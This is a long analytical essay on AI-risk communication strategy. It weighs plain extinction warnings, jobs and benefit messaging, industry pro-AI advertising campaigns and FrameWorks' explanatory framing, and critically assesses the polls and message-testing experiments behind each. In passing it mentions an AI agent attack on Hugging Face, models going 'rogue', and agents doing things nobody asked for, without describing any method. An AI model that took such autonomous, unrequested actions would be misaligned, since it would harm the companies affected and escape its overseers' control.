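Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners notice when speakers are embarrassed by a belief or are holding something back. He recalls a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest answer was that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

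Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to say outright that AI could cause extinction and to demand stricter rules. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill had already been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were describing AI regulation as a gift to China or to big technology companies, which suggested to him that they hadn't understood the danger. He argues that asking for an annual report looked suspicious if the bill's supporters really thought everyone might die. He admits that the episode is consistent with both conclusions.

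In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour also make the moral argument that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. Some readers objected that leaving something out is not a lie, but *On Lies and Liars* disputes this. A thirty-second advertisement has to leave out nearly everything, so omission alone can't make it dishonest. A better test is whether viewers would feel deceived if they later learned the sponsor's main concern.

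A union that runs the jobs script because it worries about jobs would pass that test. A group that mainly fears extinction might not, unless it said so where viewers could easily find it. Trippenbach and colleagues published their plan to use worries about jobs and children to win rules against catastrophe, so an industry lobbyist could quote the plan against any campaign that follows it.

An experiment could measure how much such a discovery reduces trust. Everyone would watch the jobs script, and a random half would then learn that the sponsor's main worry is extinction. Researchers would then compare the two halves' trust and their support for the proposed law. Soares supports his case with anecdotes, which make a loss of trust plausible but give little indication of its size.

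### Which law the support is for

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI expects lawmakers to weaken most safety bills until the bills achieve nothing, because lawmakers form coalitions by trading concessions. MIRI thinks they will pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) would kill everyone, including their own children.

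Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), apply the same reasoning to the public. A ban would require giving up economic and military advantages and pressuring countries that refuse to join. They argue that vague dislike of AI can't sustain a policy this demanding and will produce half-measures.

ControlAI therefore counts it as a failure when its staff spend time promoting concern about job loss, AI ethics or autonomous weapons. It campaigned against deepfakes in its first year and still thinks they need legislation, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk. It also refuses to support moratoriums on data centres because it thinks they don't deal with the danger from superintelligence.

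Both sides cite the environmental movement but draw opposite lessons from it. Trippenbach and colleagues admire how separate campaigns merged into one political cause. Miotti and his co-authors think the merger made the movement prominent but unfocused, so it ended up opposing things that would help the climate, such as nuclear power.

The strength of this argument depends on how drastic a law must be to prevent a catastrophe. If testing before release and independent audits would be enough, a campaign about children could plausibly lead to a law requiring them, and participants in Engagious' focus groups supported testing whether or not they feared catastrophe. If only a worldwide halt would be enough, it's hard to see how a campaign about jobs would lead to one.

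Plain warnings may not lead to a pause. Soares mentions an interview Vance gave shortly after reading *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong. When asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue. Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real problem. But Vance's concern about China was also a reason not to pause, and no description of the danger would remove it.

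Groups that speak plainly about extinction also ask for smaller steps in the short term. MIRI wants governments to prepare an "off-switch" that would let them halt AI development later. PauseAI supports a bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. ControlAI's British campaign asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which many people who would lead with AI's effect on jobs also want.

### A premise many people already accept

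About six in ten Americans tell pollsters that AI could put humankind's future at risk. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70% agreed with the sentence from the 2023 extinction statement. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in a 2024 survey. A campaign that avoids mentioning extinction for fear of sounding mad may be worrying about a reaction that most viewers wouldn't have.

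This seems to conflict with ControlAI's claim that most people have never heard the problem explained, but both could be true. A viewer might pick up the idea from films and agree with it in a poll without knowing that any expert takes it seriously. Miotti and his co-authors say the public and politicians don't know that leading figures in AI fear extinction, or that governments could prevent it by prohibiting superintelligence. If they are right, the extinction script should spend less of its thirty seconds on how machines might kill people and more on who is worried and what they want done.

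### Making it easier for officials to speak

An official may fear superintelligence but stay silent because no colleague seems to share the fear. If enough colleagues voice it publicly, the next official risks less by joining them. ControlAI tries to start this process by briefing lawmakers one at a time and asking each to sign a statement. By March 2026, it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries (ControlAI, 2026).

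García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes her meetings in Britain up to May 2025. If she said that AI posed an extinction risk, she would have to prove it, and a policy adviser from a small nonprofit lacks the authority to do so. So she hands over the 2023 statement and watches the politician read the list of signatories. When someone suggests that company chiefs are exaggerating to attract investment, she points to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were willing to give up valuable shares. The plain message works in these meetings partly because people with more authority have already delivered it.

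One in three of the lawmakers she met supported the campaign, and the rate later rose to about one in two. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author report that the campaign had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. These include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, according to ControlAI's list of supporters. lgonza and the co-author compare the campaign with eight others in Britain and rank it among the fastest. They disclose that they belong to a community that works with ControlAI.

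The ranking looks less impressive when only MPs are counted. The 125 include peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which leaves about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained 192 MPs in about five and a half years, which is also 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, gained 87 in one year. ControlAI had a harder start than either, though, with no parliamentary contacts, about three people doing the work, and a subject most politicians knew little about.

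The wording of the statement matters more than the number of names. It reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company chiefs have called extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialised AI, says superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation. A politician can sign it without personally predicting extinction or asking for a ban. García Martínez says people had told ControlAI that no lawmaker would support such strong wording. The signatures count against that prediction, but they support a milder message than the one in the extinction script.

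In the UK, ControlAI has counted 21 speeches, articles and interviews in which a lawmaker it had briefed explicitly mentioned extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence. This number is smaller, but it is better evidence that briefings get officials to talk. The House of Lords has also held two debates on the subject. In March 2026, a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, though the Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote. Some of these lawmakers might have spoken without a briefing, because those who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore the invitation.

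American politicians have also become more open. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that an April 2026 congressional discussion about AI's potential turned to lawmakers' fears, including fears of "destruction". Senator Josh Hawley later demanded answers from OpenAI about its models going "rogue", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. His letter followed the Hugging Face attack, which probably prompted it, although years of warnings may have affected how he understood the attack.

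### The book's campaign and reception

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. A MIRI newsletter of the same name called it the institute's "major attempt" to warn policymakers and the public. MIRI asked supporters to order copies early so that the book would reach the bestseller lists, and MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) offered help to reading groups. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes the book as a bet that the public is sick of evasive, focus-group-tested language and might respond to an unambiguous case.

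According to MIRI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that the book was available in seven other languages by June 2026. Wikipedia's article on the book records that the *Guardian* praised its clarity, while Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review from closer to the AI safety field, complains that roughly two-thirds of the book retells an argument from 2005 to 2008, and that many people who have since joined the field don't share MIRI's outlook.

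Before publication, Soares treated the book's endorsements as evidence that people were ready for blunt speech. MIRI had approached about seven national security professionals; five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. But Soares also reports that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and that few of the celebrities MIRI emailed without an introduction replied. Some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not endorse it publicly, so two authors speaking plainly had not yet made it safe for politicians to do the same.

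A bestseller shows that many people will pay to read a warning of extinction, but the bet was about the wider public, most of whom never read such books.

### Three studies of warnings about extinction

The earliest study that advocates of stating the risk plainly can cite is Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, from 2023. In it, 500 American and Dutch adults ranked possible causes of human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. They then read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN report of Stephen Hawking's warning, and answered again. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and 40% moved AI up their list or added it. Videos raised the estimates more than articles did. The study came out before the extinction statement, when most people had heard much less about the subject, so the same material might have a smaller effect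 now.

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts in a survey that took about three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 2% said they were less concerned.

At the Harvard event in March 2026, which lasted about an hour, Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the effect because respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The table shows the changes at each level of familiarity.

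| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about it before.) The drop in the experts' estimates comes from only two people, too few to show that expertise makes people resistant to the arguments. Before the event, people who knew a lot gave estimates similar to the newcomers'. If such arguments raised estimates permanently, one might expect the well-informed to have started higher. Perhaps the effect fades, or perhaps the newcomers who chose to attend were already unusually worried.

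None of the studies had a control group, so it is unclear how much of the six-point rise at Harvard came from the arguments and how much from a wish to agree with the speaker, Soares, who also co-authored the study. The lack of a control group is a particular problem for the Observatory's ranking question, because people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will have AI in mind when they list causes of extinction. The Observatory's 40% figure also counts people who moved AI up the list without subtracting those who moved it down, so random changes of mind could only increase it.

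Self-selection makes it harder to apply a result to other people. The people who chose to attend the Harvard event may have been more open to the arguments than most Americans, which would exaggerate the effect, or already so convinced that their views could shift little, which would understate it. Only about half of them completed both surveys. Twenty of Wilson's readers were friends and family who, by his account, had listened to him talk about AI for months. His other 80 readers and all of the Observatory's participants came from Prolific, a survey platform, and were probably closer to an ordinary audience.

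Wilson also relied on readers to report their own change of mind. They could choose "less", "no change" or one of three degrees of "more", so someone who picked an answer at random would report more concern 60% of the time. Some readers whose views hadn't changed might also have chosen "slightly more" to be polite. Excluding the 27% who chose that answer, the share reporting more concern falls from 79% to 52%.

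Wilson did assign the four texts at random, so comparing them is fairer. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest, at 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally scored lowest, at 1.24. With only 25 readers per text, chance could easily explain this gap. If the difference held up in a larger test, it would suggest that extinction messages do badly when they are abstract, and that campaigners could fix this by telling a better story.

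None of the three studies questioned people again later or recorded whether they did anything.

### Whether the public has been warned

Trippenbach and colleagues think that three years of warnings about extinction mobilised almost nobody. Miotti and his co-authors reply that most people never heard the warnings. One statement in 2023 produced a few days of news, and many of the signatories then went back to discussing other things. A senator asked Sam Altman whether he had meant jobs when he called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence, and Altman talked about employment without correcting him. Politicians tell ControlAI that someone who feared everyone would die wouldn't stop at signing one statement.

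ControlAI's own figures support the claim that few people have heard the message often. Based on a marketing rule of thumb, it expects that people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. Its material has had about 200 million views, which is fewer than one per American adult even if every view came from the United States. About 30,000 people have used its tools to contact their lawmakers, so some people act on a warning of extinction.

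If campaigners could always say that the public needed a few more advertisements, the reply would be impossible to refute. Miotti and his co-authors come close to saying this when they predict benefits even after hundreds of views, a prediction they acknowledge no academic research supports. But their claim that people need at least seven to ten views can be tested.

A commenter on ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* thinks the main obstacle is a conflict of interests rather than ignorance. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings with British ministers from late 2024 to the end of 2025, by lgonza's count, while ControlAI had about one. Several of those companies' leaders signed the extinction statement, so they already know the argument. Miotti and his co-authors answer that almost nobody wants to die, whatever their interests. That is true,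 but two people who want to live can still disagree about a ban if one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 70%.

A large field experiment could help decide whether warnings fail or have hardly been tried. Researchers would randomly assign local television markets to the extinction script, the jobs script or neither, and buy enough airtime for typical viewers to see their script ten times. Several weeks later, they would ask residents what they had heard about AI and what they wanted the government to do, and count messages to representatives. If viewers could repeat the extinction warning but contacted their representatives no more than people who saw neither script, Trippenbach and colleagues would be right. If viewers couldn't repeat the warning, they would still not have absorbed it. If they did contact their representatives, researchers could tell from the messages whether they wanted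 a ban, and from messages in the jobs markets whether those viewers wanted safety testing or only retraining.

ControlAI proposes to spend $16 million a year on advertisements and to concentrate on carefully selected states. It could run much of this experiment by choosing some of the places at random.

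## The case for stressing benefits and national leadership

Both of the advertising group's scripts describe something going wrong. Many AI developers, investors and officials think the public already hears too many stories like these. They would rather the group filmed a patient whose tumour an AI system spotted early, or an electrician with two years' work on a new data centre, and ended the advert by saying that America has to stay ahead of China.

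Their main argument is that lawmakers who respond to public fear will tend to block too much, because deaths from delay are harder to see than deaths from an accident. If AI helps researchers cure diseases, people will die every year that a law holds it back, but nobody will be able to identify them. After an AI accident, reporters can name the victims and interview their families. This side can point to nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident made reactors more expensive, power companies went on burning coal, whose smoke kills people every year.

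Competition with China makes delay look even worse. If China will build the most powerful systems anyway, an American pause only changes who owns them. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) quotes the White House's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". President Trump has made a similar argument about local communities, writing that they should refuse data centres only if they want to end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *'Backwards and poor': Trump slams local pushback against AI data centers*.

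The argument is much stronger against some rules than others. A law that delays a cancer-screening tool by two years could lead to deaths. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could accept everything this side says about medicine and still want to slow development of the most powerful systems, because cures only help people if humanity survives. Getting ahead of China also helps only if the winner can control what it has built. The strategy makes most sense to people who think the chance of catastrophe is tiny.

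### Build American AI and Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a $100 million network. It promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or hold back AI's benefits, according to Fortune (2025). It copied the structure of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. One affiliate backs Democrats, another backs Republicans, and the nonprofit Build American AI runs issue ads. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists the biggest named donors as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife ($25 million together) and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($12.5 million each in 2025).

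Build American AI followed in October 2025, with plans to spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring. It wants Congress to set national rules so that companies don't face different ones in each state. The network's leaders told Axios they would highlight AI's opportunities for workers and communities and challenge "misinformation" from ideological groups. During the 2026 primaries, the two organisations said they would spend $140 million on the midterms, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*.

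Some of the early advertisements asked viewers for their contact details to help American AI "beat China" and keep jobs at home. Build American AI then announced more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* put the cost of these advertisements at $500,000 to $600,000, for 10 to 12 million views. If every supporter came from them, the group paid about a dollar per supporter and signed up one person for every 20 to 24 views.

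That is a good response rate, but it's unclear what people thought they were supporting. Some advertisements said "Congress must act now", which would also appeal to someone who wants strict regulation. But the group's draft letter for supporters to send asks lawmakers to remove unnecessary regulations. The list may still be useful in lobbying. A similar list helped the cryptocurrency industry persuade politicians that crypto voters existed, and in Transformer's view, Build American AI is following that model.

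The network also believes that people who use AI more will be less receptive to "AI-doomer" sentiment. Weekly users do tend to be less afraid, but the Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more while their views of it got worse. The network could still be right if opinion soured mainly among people who don't use AI, but the poll suggests that the industry can't rely on adoption alone to improve public opinion.

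By the time of the data-centre campaign in August 2026, Build American AI had about $50 million and had taken up some of its opponents' concerns. Axios reported that it held up Texas as a model because the governor wants data centres to pay for what they consume, and that it said construction must benefit communities first. This is close to the most popular position in Navigator Research's *AI and Data Centers*, which was to build while protecting consumers from high costs and environmental damage. The group's social media posts were blunter. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) quotes one that calls data centres job providers but begins "Data centers are not evil", which would introduce the accusation to anyone who hadn't heard it.

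The group also reportedly paid for messengers without disclosing the connection to viewers. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) summarises a *WIRED* article reporting that Build American AI used outside vendors to reach left-leaning influencers and ran undisclosed advertising on TikTok and Instagram. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry, calls this "deceptive". According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign encouraged creators to say that China's progress could threaten American jobs, data privacy and national security.

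On this account, a campaign that complains about fear was also using it, but about China instead of the technology. Followers would probably take the warning as the creator's own opinion, which could make it more persuasive until they learn about the payment. That discovery would then be a problem for both the creator and the group.

### Why one poll found 56% in favour

In July 2026, the polling firm HarrisX found that 56% of 2,011 registered voters had a favourable view of AI and 36% an unfavourable one. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026), published in the *New York Post*, contrasted this result with the media's focus on controversies. RMG Research's poll for Leading the Future produced a similar result, but several other polls found the reverse.

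A Fox News poll asked whether people had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of AI, and a majority said unfavourable. NBC News asked voters to rate a list of public figures and institutions that included AI, and only the Democratic Party and Iran rated worse, according to Fortune (2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* asked about AI's impact over the next decade. The October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked separately about society and about the respondent. The last column of the table excludes respondents who didn't take a side.

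| Poll | What it asked about | Positive | Negative | Positive share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarrisX, from Barrab | View of AI | 56% | 36% | 61% |
| RMG Research, from Axios | AI's impact | 52% | 36% | 59% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, from The Pulse of NH | Good or bad for you | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Fox News | Opinion of AI | 43% | 54% | 44% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, from The Pulse of NH | Good or bad for society | 42% | 57% | 42% |
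| NBC News, from Fortune | View of AI | 26% | 46% | 36% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the country over ten years | 17% | 42% | 29% |

The results differ partly because more people took a side in some polls than in others. In the Annenberg survey, 41% gave neither a positive nor a negative answer, compared with 3% in the Fox poll. This makes Annenberg's 17% look worse than it is. But it doesn't explain the reversal, because HarrisX and RMG are still well ahead of the rest in the last column.

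People also judge AI's effect on themselves differently from its effect on society. In the ABC poll, they were evenly divided on whether AI is good for them personally, but most thought it was bad for society. People who tell HarrisX that they have a favourable view of AI may be thinking of their own uses for it, such as a chatbot that writes their emails, rather than its effect on society.

The wording of questions about benefits makes an even bigger difference. In the HarrisX poll, 72% agreed that AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks. In the ABC poll, only 34% saw a "big chance" that AI would make everyday tasks easier. The HarrisX statement is easier to agree with because it is only about whether AI could help some people with some tasks.

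Wording doesn't fully explain the difference, because Fox and HarrisX both asked whether people's opinions were favourable and got opposite results. Navigator's figure, 49% favourable, fell between them. The samples may have differed. In another poll that month, HarrisX and The Harris Poll recruited people from opt-in web panels (Harvard Harris Poll, 2026), and people who volunteer for online surveys may like technology more than most. But YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, and its polls have found plenty of pessimism about AI. The order of questions could also matter. If voters in the HarrisX poll had just agreed that AI saves time and is starting a new industrial revolution, as 71% did, they would have had its advantages in mind. HarrisX's web page about the poll gives neither the question order nor the sponsor.

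People can also view AI favourably and want much stricter rules. The same two Harris firms later found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). The campaign's central demand is that federal law override state AI laws, but the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, reports bipartisan opposition to this in three surveys. None of these polls shows whether an advertisement about benefits changes anyone's mind.

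### What positive messages changed in experiments

Two experiments show that positive messages about AI can change minds, although they had less effect on views about regulation. The first dealt with AI's environmental effects, which Americans grew more concerned about over the year to September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about how AI can save energy, to read about how much energy it consumes, or to read nothing. It made little difference whether the text was attributed to a scientist or to the news.

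Respondents rated AI's effect on the environment on a scale from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing averaged 8.5, a slightly positive view. The table shows how far each text moved ratings relative to that group. Asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Text about saving energy | Text about consuming energy |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
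| AI is good for humanity | +1.8* | −10.5 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Support for environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2* | +5.4 |
| Intention to use AI | −0.6* | −9.3 |
| Willingness to pay for a chatbot | +8.0 | −4.1* |

The positive text clearly had the intended effect on people's views about the environment and subsidies. It also made people more willing to pay for a chatbot, which has nothing to do with heating a building, so good news about one kind of AI can help sell another. Brodeur and colleagues found a similar preference for AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines.

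Positive messaging did much less for the campaign's political aims. The paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages, but the combined effect was not significant even on the researchers' more lenient one-sided test. Only the version attributed to the news had a significant effect. Support for regulation averaged 41.7 on a scale from −100 to 100 in the group that read nothing, so a drop of four points would still leave people clearly in favour.

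The two texts differed in topic as well as tone. The positive one was about energy efficiency in buildings, which is also what the subsidy was for, while the negative one covered AI in general. This could explain why the positive text did so well on subsidies and why only the negative one affected views about humanity.

An experiment from May 2024, published in *Science Communication*, used broader texts and found a similar pattern. About 3,000 Americans read either a roughly 400-word mock news article about AI's benefits, a matching article about its risks, or only a short definition of AI. The articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. On a seven-point scale, the benefits article raised expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 and the risks article lowered them by 0.80. Support for developing AI rose by 0.24 after the benefits article and fell by 0.67 after the risks article.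 The benefits article had no significant effect on support for federal regulation, while the risks article increased it by 0.21.

The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so no one was removed from it for skimming, and the remaining readers may have been more conscientious than the control group. That could have affected both articles' results, but it wouldn't easily explain why one article changed opinion so much more than the other.

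Four hundred words is also far more than a television advertisement can fit. An earlier experiment used a single sentence for each side. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither sentence, 59% among those who read the positive one, and 55% among those who read the negative one. A thirty-second script falls between these two lengths. Neither of the larger experiments showed people both sides, but viewers would see both during an election.

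The results are encouraging for a company that wants to sell thermostats or win a subsidy, but less so for one that wants lighter regulation, because the positive texts barely reduced support for rules and the negative texts increased it.

### Jobs and China are harder to sell

Build American AI's favourite benefit is job creation, which many voters doubt. In a December 2025 survey by Scott Rasmussen, 27% of voters thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminates and 49% thought it wouldn't (Napolitan News Service, 2025). The share concerned that AI will take jobs was 77%, up seven points since July. Rasmussen's firm, RMG, has also polled for Leading the Future, so the campaign would find it hard to accuse him of bias.

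People seem to distinguish between the economy and jobs. In Blue Rose's research for Climate Power (2026), expectations were a net −9% for the US economy but −49% for the number of jobs in the US. A script that promises growth may therefore leave viewers wondering who will get the money. The government isn't well placed to reassure them, because many Americans worry that it has no plan for workers. An optimistic script also did poorly in the Engagious focus groups, although these were too small to measure how the country would respond.

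Medicine looks like a better subject. Many people already think AI has been good for health care, and a patient with an early diagnosis is as easy to picture as a worker who has lost a job. The campaign could also describe one use of AI in detail, as the energy text does. But viewers who like AI in hospitals might still want the government to test the most powerful systems, so the campaign could gain their goodwill but not their support for its bill.

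The China message draws on a goal that many Americans support but fewer treat as a high priority. RAND found in 2025 that a majority of Americans considered American leadership in AI crucial. But in the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, slightly less than half said it was highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, far fewer than said the same about keeping AI under human control. People can want both competition and control, but arguing for less control in exchange for more speed means asking them to give up the one they care about more. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't understand why China's efforts should stop America from being more humane about AI, the Los Angeles Times reported.

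### Companies that promote AI and warn about it

OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 extinction statement, but its president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigns against such warnings. OpenAI said that it neither directs the group nor has insight into its operations, and it urged groups that promote AI to be clear about their positions and avoid misleading tactics, according to Cadena 3's *Grupo respaldado por Andreessen y Horowitz lanza campaña publicitaria*. In September 2026, Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

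Anthropic has a similar problem. It sells AI and gives money to Public First's campaign for tighter rules. Transformer notes that this campaign describes itself as a fight against "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

A company can consistently believe that AI might cure diseases if developers keep control of it and do terrible damage if they don't. The problem is advertisements that mention only the benefits. By autumn 2026, the leaders of several frontier companies were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while Trump was calling warnings about AI a "hoax". Someone who saw an advertisement about winning the AI race could have read the same morning that leaders of companies in the race wanted to slow down. Opponents can easily answer such an advertisement by quoting the industry's own executives.

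A company that fears catastrophe but mentions only cancer patients in its ads risks looking as dishonest as a group that has the same fear but talks only about jobs. The company chief in the advertising group's dilemma could avoid this risk with a script in which he describes a cure, admits the danger and says what the government should require of his company. That script would be harder to fit into thirty seconds, and the experiments on positive messages didn't test anything like it.

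## The case for explaining AI instead of alarming or reassuring people

The FrameWorks Institute would reject both of the advertising group's scripts and the film about the cancer patient. Its August 2026 toolkit describes two stories that dominate public talk about AI. In one, AI is inevitable progress that makes life easier. In the other, it is an independent force that threatens humanity, jobs and social life. Nobody is in charge of AI in either story, so someone who believes one of them has little reason to ask who made a harmful system or to expect a law to help.

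*Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) had already described nearly the same two ways of thinking. The FrameWorks Institute (2021) based its early work on 25 interviews with members of the public in October 2020. In its 2026 brief, the institute adds that people tend to see AI as something they buy and to blame any harm on whoever misused it. For example, if police software sends too many patrols to a Black neighbourhood, they look for a bad officer instead of examining the data.

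A FrameWorks script might therefore follow that software. It learns from old arrest records. Police made more arrests in Black neighbourhoods partly because they patrolled them more, so the software sends still more patrols there. The script would compare AI to an echo or an amplifier of society's biases, show the people who chose the data, and argue that technology should treat everyone justly. (The toolkit advises communicators both to start with explanation and to lead with justice. Its sample message starts with a definition of AI.)

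### What FrameWorks tested

Of the 8,255 people in the research, 7,867 took part in three online survey experiments, according to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement. Researchers randomly assigned each person to read a short message for at least 30 seconds or to go straight to the questions. They tested 32 messages in all, so about 225 people read each one if the groups were equal. They also held six focus groups of six people. In a pilot survey, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions and answered the same questions again.

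Some of the explanations changed what people believed. The message that AI echoes society's biases barely increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm (1.75% above the group that read nothing), but a version about powerful people's control of AI increased it by 6.5%. Describing the people who build and run AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% or 6%, depending on the version. FrameWorks concludes that the echo message works best when tied to power, but it compared the versions only with the group that read nothing, not with each other.

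Some of the successes are probably due to chance. Each survey had five sets of questions, so testing the 32 messages involved at least 160 comparisons. About eight of these would pass the usual 5% test by luck alone, and FrameWorks mentions no correction for this.

A bigger problem is that none of the 32 messages presented AI as inevitable progress or as an independent threat, so the experiments can't show that either story makes people feel powerless or that explanation does better. The surveys did ask whether people thought the government, companies and society could reduce bias in AI, and whether they supported laws such as mandatory audits. The charts in the supplement leave out the answers to both questions, although FrameWorks tells communicators that talking about power increases support for regulation. The charts also leave out the messages about justice.

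Leading with justice could make AI a more partisan issue. FrameWorks addresses the end of its toolkit to "progressive movements", and most of its longer messages name Black, Brown and low-income communities as those AI harms most. About 40% of survey respondents were Republicans or leaned Republican, so FrameWorks could check whether the messages worked on them, but it hasn't published results by party.

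### Whether the definition fits AI agents

In the toolkit, the FrameWorks Institute expands its definition of AI from finding patterns to also using them to make predictions or support decisions. It also warns against describing AI as if it had intentions, motives or agency.

This definition fits the software that FrameWorks first studied. A child-welfare program gives a family a risk score, and a social worker decides what to do. The definition fits an AI agent less well. An agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing a command, running it, reading the result and writing the next command. Each step may still be a prediction based on patterns in data, as the definition says, but no person has to read the result before the agent takes the next step.

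A good definition should help people guess what a thing might do. Someone who knew only this definition would struggle to believe the story of the Hugging Face attack, because a system that finds patterns doesn't sound capable of breaking into a company. One of the sample texts in the FrameWorks Institute's brief also says that humans are required to interpret and use AI's results. That was reasonable for a risk score, but it is wrong for an agent that acts on its own results.

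The age of the research explains some of this. The FrameWorks Institute reports that its survey experiments ended in March 2023 and its last interviews took place in August 2024. (These dates don't quite fit together, because the focus groups that reportedly helped shape the surveys met five months later, in August 2023.) FrameWorks counted agreement with "AI can do everything it needs without humans" as a misconception in its last survey. The statement is still false if taken literally, but someone who agreed with it today because they had read about AI agents would be marked wrong for an answer based on real understanding.

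FrameWorks could fix the definition without giving up its main point, that people are responsible for what AI does. A company is responsible for its agent because it builds the agent, gives it access to other systems and decides how closely to watch it, whether or not the agent has goals. FrameWorks could define AI systems as computer programs that learn from large amounts of data, and add that some can now carry out long tasks without anyone checking each step and that AI systems sometimes do things nobody asked for. This definition would probably reassure people less than the original. Researchers could show people one definition or the other and ask what such a system might do and who would be to blame.

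### The mental-models method

Explanations also have to be correct, and one of FrameWorks' examples seems to have its facts backwards. It describes health insurance software that uses past spending to work out who needs extra care. In the example, Black families miss out because they have spent less and the software therefore labels them high-risk. But software looking for people who need extra care would choose the high-risk ones. For the example to work, low spending would have to make these patients look healthier than they are. An expert would probably have noticed this, and a careful reader might have too, by trying to explain the example aloud.

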